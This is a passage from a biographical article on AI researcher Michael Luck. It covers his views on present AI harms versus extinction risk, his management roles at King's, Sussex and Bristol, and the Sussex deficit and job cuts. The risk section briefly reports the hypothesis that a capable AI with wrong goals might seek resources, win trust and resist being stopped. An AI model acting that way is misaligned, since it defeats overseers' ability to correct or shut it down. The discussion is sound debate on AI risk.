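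On 13 June 2025, Luck gave a lecture to PhD students at the University of Vigo in Spain. The abstract, in Universidade de Vigo's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes the question of why AI deserves particular attention now when it has existed for more than 50 years. According to the abstract, AI must become safer and more trustworthy if people are to adopt it more widely in many areas. The abstract does not mention existential risk or rank dangers.

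### Present harms and extinction risk

In 2023, Luck told Khajuria that there was "an awful lot of hype around existential risk", which he associated with questions about consciousness, sentience and the future of humanity. He wanted society to address bias, ethics, deployment and governance "before we even consider" the more extreme possibilities. But he also said that researchers should anticipate difficulties they had not yet met as systems became more powerful.

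On 30 May 2023, five days after King's published the conversation, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement with a different emphasis. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

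Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) gave a fuller argument in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Companies are trying to build systems that act on their own, but nobody knows how to ensure that they pursue the goals their developers intend. A capable system with the wrong goals might seek resources, win people's trust and resist attempts to stop it. Safety research and regulation take years, so governments that wait for clear proof of danger may act too late. None of this requires the system to be conscious, so Luck missed the main argument when he grouped existential risk with consciousness and sentience.

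Those who put present harms first reply that the evidence for them is much better than for extinction, which has no comparable record. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors answered an open letter calling for a pause in AI training by objecting that it dwelt on hypothetical dangers while companies were already exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. Deaths have also been documented. Lomuscio cited a self-driving Uber car that killed a woman wheeling a bicycle, although its sensors had detected her several seconds earlier.

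Some critics also doubt the motives behind the warnings. In *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (King's College London, 2023), Peta Masters worried that leading developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists. This is a reason for caution about the companies' claims, but it applies less to academics such as Bengio.

Better evidence of present harms is a good reason to act on them, but it does not show that other risks should wait. A government can regulate lending and fund research on controlling advanced AI at the same time. By November 2023, 28 governments had agreed that the risks of the most advanced general-purpose systems needed attention, according to the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*.

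Luck's research on norms had allowed for agents that deliberately break rules that get in the way of their goals. The danger that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues describe is a more serious form of this problem, and students at Luck's centre were already working on it. Jazon Szabo and Alex Jackson, listed by STAI CDT in its first cohort, both chose projects on making AI agents act in line with human values. Luck's list of present problems was sound, but it should already have included the control of AI agents.

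## University management at King's, Sussex and Bristol

Luck moved into management in 2011, and each of his posts since then has carried different powers. In a UK university, a head of department usually runs one subject, deciding who teaches what, whom to recruit and how to stay within a budget set by others. An executive dean runs a faculty, a group of related departments, and divides money and posts among them. A provost manages the deans, oversees their budgets and coordinates academic plans across the university, subject to the vice-chancellor and the governing council. These duties vary between universities. At Sussex, the provost also answers for academic performance and deputises for the vice-chancellor, according to the University of Sussex's *introducing Professor Michael Luck, Deputy Vice-Chancellor and Provost* (2023).

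### King's College London

Luck headed the Department of Informatics for two years before he became executive dean of Natural and Mathematical Sciences in 2013. He ran the faculty for almost seven years, and in his last year he also directed the new doctoral centre. Bashir Al-Hashimi, a computer engineer who was then a dean at Southampton, was due to succeed him in April 2020.

The faculty grew in this period. In the King's College London announcement *Professor Bashir M. Al-Hashimi to lead Natural & Mathematical Sciences* (2019), Evelyn Welch, then provost for arts and sciences, said King's had "invested heavily" in the faculty and that it had become one of the country's leading science faculties. She expected Al-Hashimi to expand its engineering teaching and research. The announcement attributes the investment to King's as a whole; a dean can argue for such money and decide where much of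 it goes, but cannot grant it. The announcement gives no figures for staff, students or income.

Sasha Roseneil, the vice-chancellor of Sussex, gave Luck more personal credit when the university announced his appointment in February 2023, saying he had "played a major role" in the success of science and engineering at King's and in large building projects there. She was presenting her own choice of deputy, so some generosity is to be expected. Neither announcement mentions cuts or disputes, though such announcements seldom do. They support the claim that the faculty expanded while Luck was dean, but give little evidence of how much of the expansion was his doing.

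### The move to faculties at Sussex

Luck started at Sussex on 1 September 2023, taking over from the interim provost, Keith Jones. In the University of Sussex's *Michael Luck introduction video* (2023), he said he was attracted to Sussex partly because it had been a pioneer in AI when he began his career. His main task in his first year was to set up faculties.

Before Luck arrived, the University of Sussex had proposed to staff that its Business School and its School of Media, Arts and Humanities should each become a faculty, and that it should create two more, one for the social sciences and one for science, engineering and medicine. Luck was responsible for carrying out this plan and leading the recruitment of the four executive deans, who would report to him. Until they were in post, he managed the heads of the individual schools. He told staff that a working group would deal with the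 consequences for Senate, the university's main academic body, and that other changes to operations and governance would follow over several months.

The four faculties were in place by the 2024/25 academic year. Each executive dean has four associate deans, for education, research, outside engagement, and equality and inclusion. The University of Sussex's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* for that year gives three reasons for the change: closer work between neighbouring disciplines, clearer links between academics and the university's leadership, and "over time" more efficient services. The university was therefore hoping for savings in later years, but it already needed money.

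### The financial shortfall

The accounts show a surplus of £96.2 million in 2023/24 and a deficit of £22.7 million a year later. Two one-off items exaggerate the fall. The surplus includes a credit of £81.7 million, because the university no longer had to help fill a gap in a national pension scheme. The deficit includes £16.1 million paid to staff who left voluntarily. The third row of the table excludes both items.

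| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | £380.6m | £348.5m |
| Reported result | £96.2m surplus | £22.7m deficit |
| Result without the two one-off items | £14.5m surplus | £6.6m deficit |
| Net cash from operations | £24.5m | £15.0m |
| Students (full-time equivalent) | 17,811 | 15,663 |
| International students on one-year taught postgraduate courses | 2,114 | 1,142 |

The underlying result therefore worsened by about £21 million in a year, a serious decline but far smaller than the one in the headline figures. The university still took in more cash from its operations than it spent on them.

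Most of the loss came from international postgraduates, whose numbers fell by 972, costing £18.4 million in fees, or about £19,000 each. The number of home undergraduates and foundation-year students fell by almost as much, 846, but this cost only £6.4 million, or about £7,600 each, because the government caps their fees. The cap had been £9,250 since 2017.

Roseneil blamed long-term underfunding, inflation and government policies that had reduced international recruitment. The fee figures largely support this, but policy towards international students does not explain an 8 per cent fall in home undergraduates, which accounted for about a quarter of the lost fee income.

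Sussex also spent £45.3 million on buildings and computer systems in 2024/25, though it paused or cancelled other projects. The largest commitment was a set of student residences that would add 1,900 bedrooms by 2028/29. Adding rooms was awkward while enrolment was falling, but the university had already put in £163.8 million of the £187.4 million budgeted, so stopping would have saved little.

### Job cuts and the response

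Sussex first asked staff to volunteer to leave in November 2024. Le Duc (2024) reported in *University looks to lay off about 300 staff* that it wanted to save £44 million and lose about 300 staff. About 350 left, roughly 8 per cent of the workforce. According to the accounts, this should save £18 million in pay, presumably per year, since that works out at about £51,000 per leaver. Sussex also cut its other running costs by £18.1 million that year, with less spending on agency staff, travel and training.

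A second voluntary scheme closed in early February 2026, according to Shipp (2026) in *Voluntary Leavers Scheme update*, and brought the total number of leavers to 528. In late May the university opened a consultation on cutting the equivalent of another 200 full-time posts, in academic departments and in services such as admissions, student support and IT. Wadsworth (2026), in *University plans to cut 200 jobs*, linked the plan to a target of £35 million in annual savings and a reported loss of 4,000 students. The reported loss is nearly twice the fall in the 2024/25 accounts, so it probably covers more than one year.

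Cutting the 200 posts would save only about £10 million a year at the first scheme's cost per head, so most of the £35 million in savings would have to come from elsewhere. Press reports often presented the cuts as the way to save the full amount.

The union Unison said the plan to cut 200 jobs at Sussex could mean losing 240 people, because some posts are part-time, according to Times Higher Education's *Sussex's plans to cut 200 jobs 'causing strain and uncertainty'* (2026). About 600 staff were at risk of selection for redundancy, according to Morning Star's *Union condemns University of Sussex threat of compulsory redundancies*. By August, the university said up to 192 of its 3,300 staff could be affected.

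Unison's regional secretary, Jo Galloway, objected that the remaining staff would have to do the work of hundreds who had already left, and said universities "cannot cut their way to stability". Three unions, Unison, Unite and the University and College Union (UCU), asked Roseneil to rule out compulsory redundancies until 31 July 2027.

Brighton and Hove News' *University strike ballot opens over threat to hundreds of jobs* (2026) appeared on 2 July, the day Roseneil told staff that Luck was leaving. In the ballot, 81 per cent of UCU members who voted backed a strike, on a turnout of 70 per cent, so about 57 per cent of the branch's members voted for it. Rowsell (2026), in *Sussex staff vote for strike action over job cuts*, reported Roseneil's point that UCU represented just under a quarter of staff. That figure makes the vote look narrower, but it leaves out the other two unions, which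 opposed the same cuts.

UCU proposed letting staff volunteer to work part-time, paying senior managers less and having the university join a campaign for more public funding. Managers agreed to a longer timetable and to consult staff about part-time work, according to le Duc (2026), in *Sussex University staff vote to strike to try to save jobs*. UCU's general secretary, Jo Grady, still warned of lasting harm to Sussex's academic reputation.

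Lippin's report in the student newspaper, *University of Sussex Staff Could Face up to 200 Redundancies* (2026), described students' concern that the cuts would lower the quality of teaching. Others feared losing specialist mentors for disabled students, or their doctoral supervisors. In *Financial challenges at Sussex and cost and staff reductions* (2026), the University of Sussex promised continuity of "appropriate supervision" and said disability advisers would remain, but it did not promise to keep the mentors.

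Final proposals were due to go to the university's Council in October. Luck had helped to review the posts, and the first staff might leave in December 2026 or early 2027, after his own departure.

The unions criticised Roseneil and "management", and none of the statements in these reports names Luck. However, his post made him responsible for academic planning and resources, and he managed the deans whose faculties had to shrink. The decision to cut was up to the vice-chancellor and Council, but Luck shares responsibility for how the academic side planned for it.

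### The recovery plan and Luck's part in it

In September 2025 Sussex launched a ten-year strategy called Sussex 2035, which Luck had helped Roseneil to prepare. The strategy would be put into practice through a series of three-year plans (University of Sussex, *Sussex 2035 strategy launched*, 2025). The first appears to be the Recovery and Rebuilding Strategic Plan, which runs from 2025 to 2028 and includes work to simplify administrative processes (University of Sussex, *Findings of the organisational level stress risk assessment*). The second voluntary scheme and the redundancy consultation took place in the plan's first year.

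In the email to staff of 2 July 2026, published by the University of Sussex, Roseneil wrote that Luck had played "a crucial role" in that first year, above all in student recruitment. Roseneil also credited him with a "more rigorous and systematic focus on academic performance" and said this was already improving the university's reputation. The email gives no figures for either claim.

Six weeks later, Sussex was still planning for fewer students and described the cuts as a way to match staffing to "current lower student numbers". Recruitment may have been higher than it would otherwise have been, but it had not recovered enough to avoid the cuts.

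The academic figures are better, though most of them concern the period before the plan. Sussex won £52.9 million in new research grants in 2024/25, a record for the university and almost 13 per cent more than the year before. Its scores in the National Student Survey, which asks final-year undergraduates about their courses, rose for a third year running, a trend that began before Luck arrived. The share of first-degree graduates in professional jobs or further study rose from 68.7 to 69.3 per cent, but the latest of them had graduated in 2022/23, also before his time. Separate pro-vice-chancellors led on research and education. Of these results, the grant record is the most likely to owe something to Luck, though the bids came from individual researchers.

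In his own statement in the email, Luck called his time at Sussex a privilege, praised staff for supporting one another, and said that three years of "difficult work", including the move to faculties, had made the university stronger. He looked forward to watching its progress "after the current period of financial stabilisation has been delivered", but did not mention redundancies. Galloway and Grady said the same period had brought heavier workloads and damaged the university's standing. These descriptions could both turn out to be true if the university balances its budget with fewer people doing more work. The financial accounts for 2025/26 and the next two years of recruitment will be better evidence than either statement.

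### Bristol

The University of Bristol advertised for a new provost in February 2026. It asked for strong financial skills and a record of leading "major organisational change" (*Deputy Vice-Chancellor and Provost*, 2026), and Luck had recent experience of both.

Bristol has over 31,000 students and 9,000 staff, about twice as many students as Sussex and nearly three times as many staff. The provost shapes academic strategy up to 2030 and leads the pro-vice-chancellors, some of whom run faculties while others cover themes across the university. Bristol had recently reorganised into three faculties, so Luck would take over an existing structure rather than having to build one first, as he had at Sussex.

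His predecessor, Judith Squires, joined Bristol in 1990 and had been provost since 2019. When the university announced Luck's appointment, it said Squires would become deputy vice-chancellor for the Temple Quarter Enterprise Campus until July 2028. She had already led the project as its senior responsible officer. The city-centre campus brings together teaching and research in digital engineering, new technologies and innovation, and is meant to attract business partners. It cost £500 million and was due to open in autumn 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Round lecture hall and recording booths* (2026). Luck mentioned the opening as one of the attractions of the job, but he may have limited influence on the campus's early years because Squires is in charge of it.

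Bristol's vice-chancellor, Evelyn Welch, moved to the university in September 2022, according to Russell Group's *Evelyn Welch*, and had earlier been a pro-vice-chancellor at Sussex. At King's, her post covered arts and sciences, including Luck's faculty, and she announced his successor as dean in 2019. She therefore knew his work as a dean at first hand, which makes his appointment at Bristol stronger evidence of his reputation as a manager than a choice based on interviews alone, but also less independent evidence.

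### Public advisory roles and fellowships

Luck also advises two public bodies. He belongs to the College of Experts of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a pool of outside specialists the department can consult. His University of Sussex biography lists the college under the culture department, which handled digital policy until the government created the science department in 2023. He also sits on the advisory team for information and communication technologies at the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds much of Britain's academic computing research. Neither university's biography describes his advice, and membership alone does not show that he has influenced policy.

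King's College London and the British Computer Society have also made Luck a fellow, as the European Association for Artificial Intelligence did in 2020.
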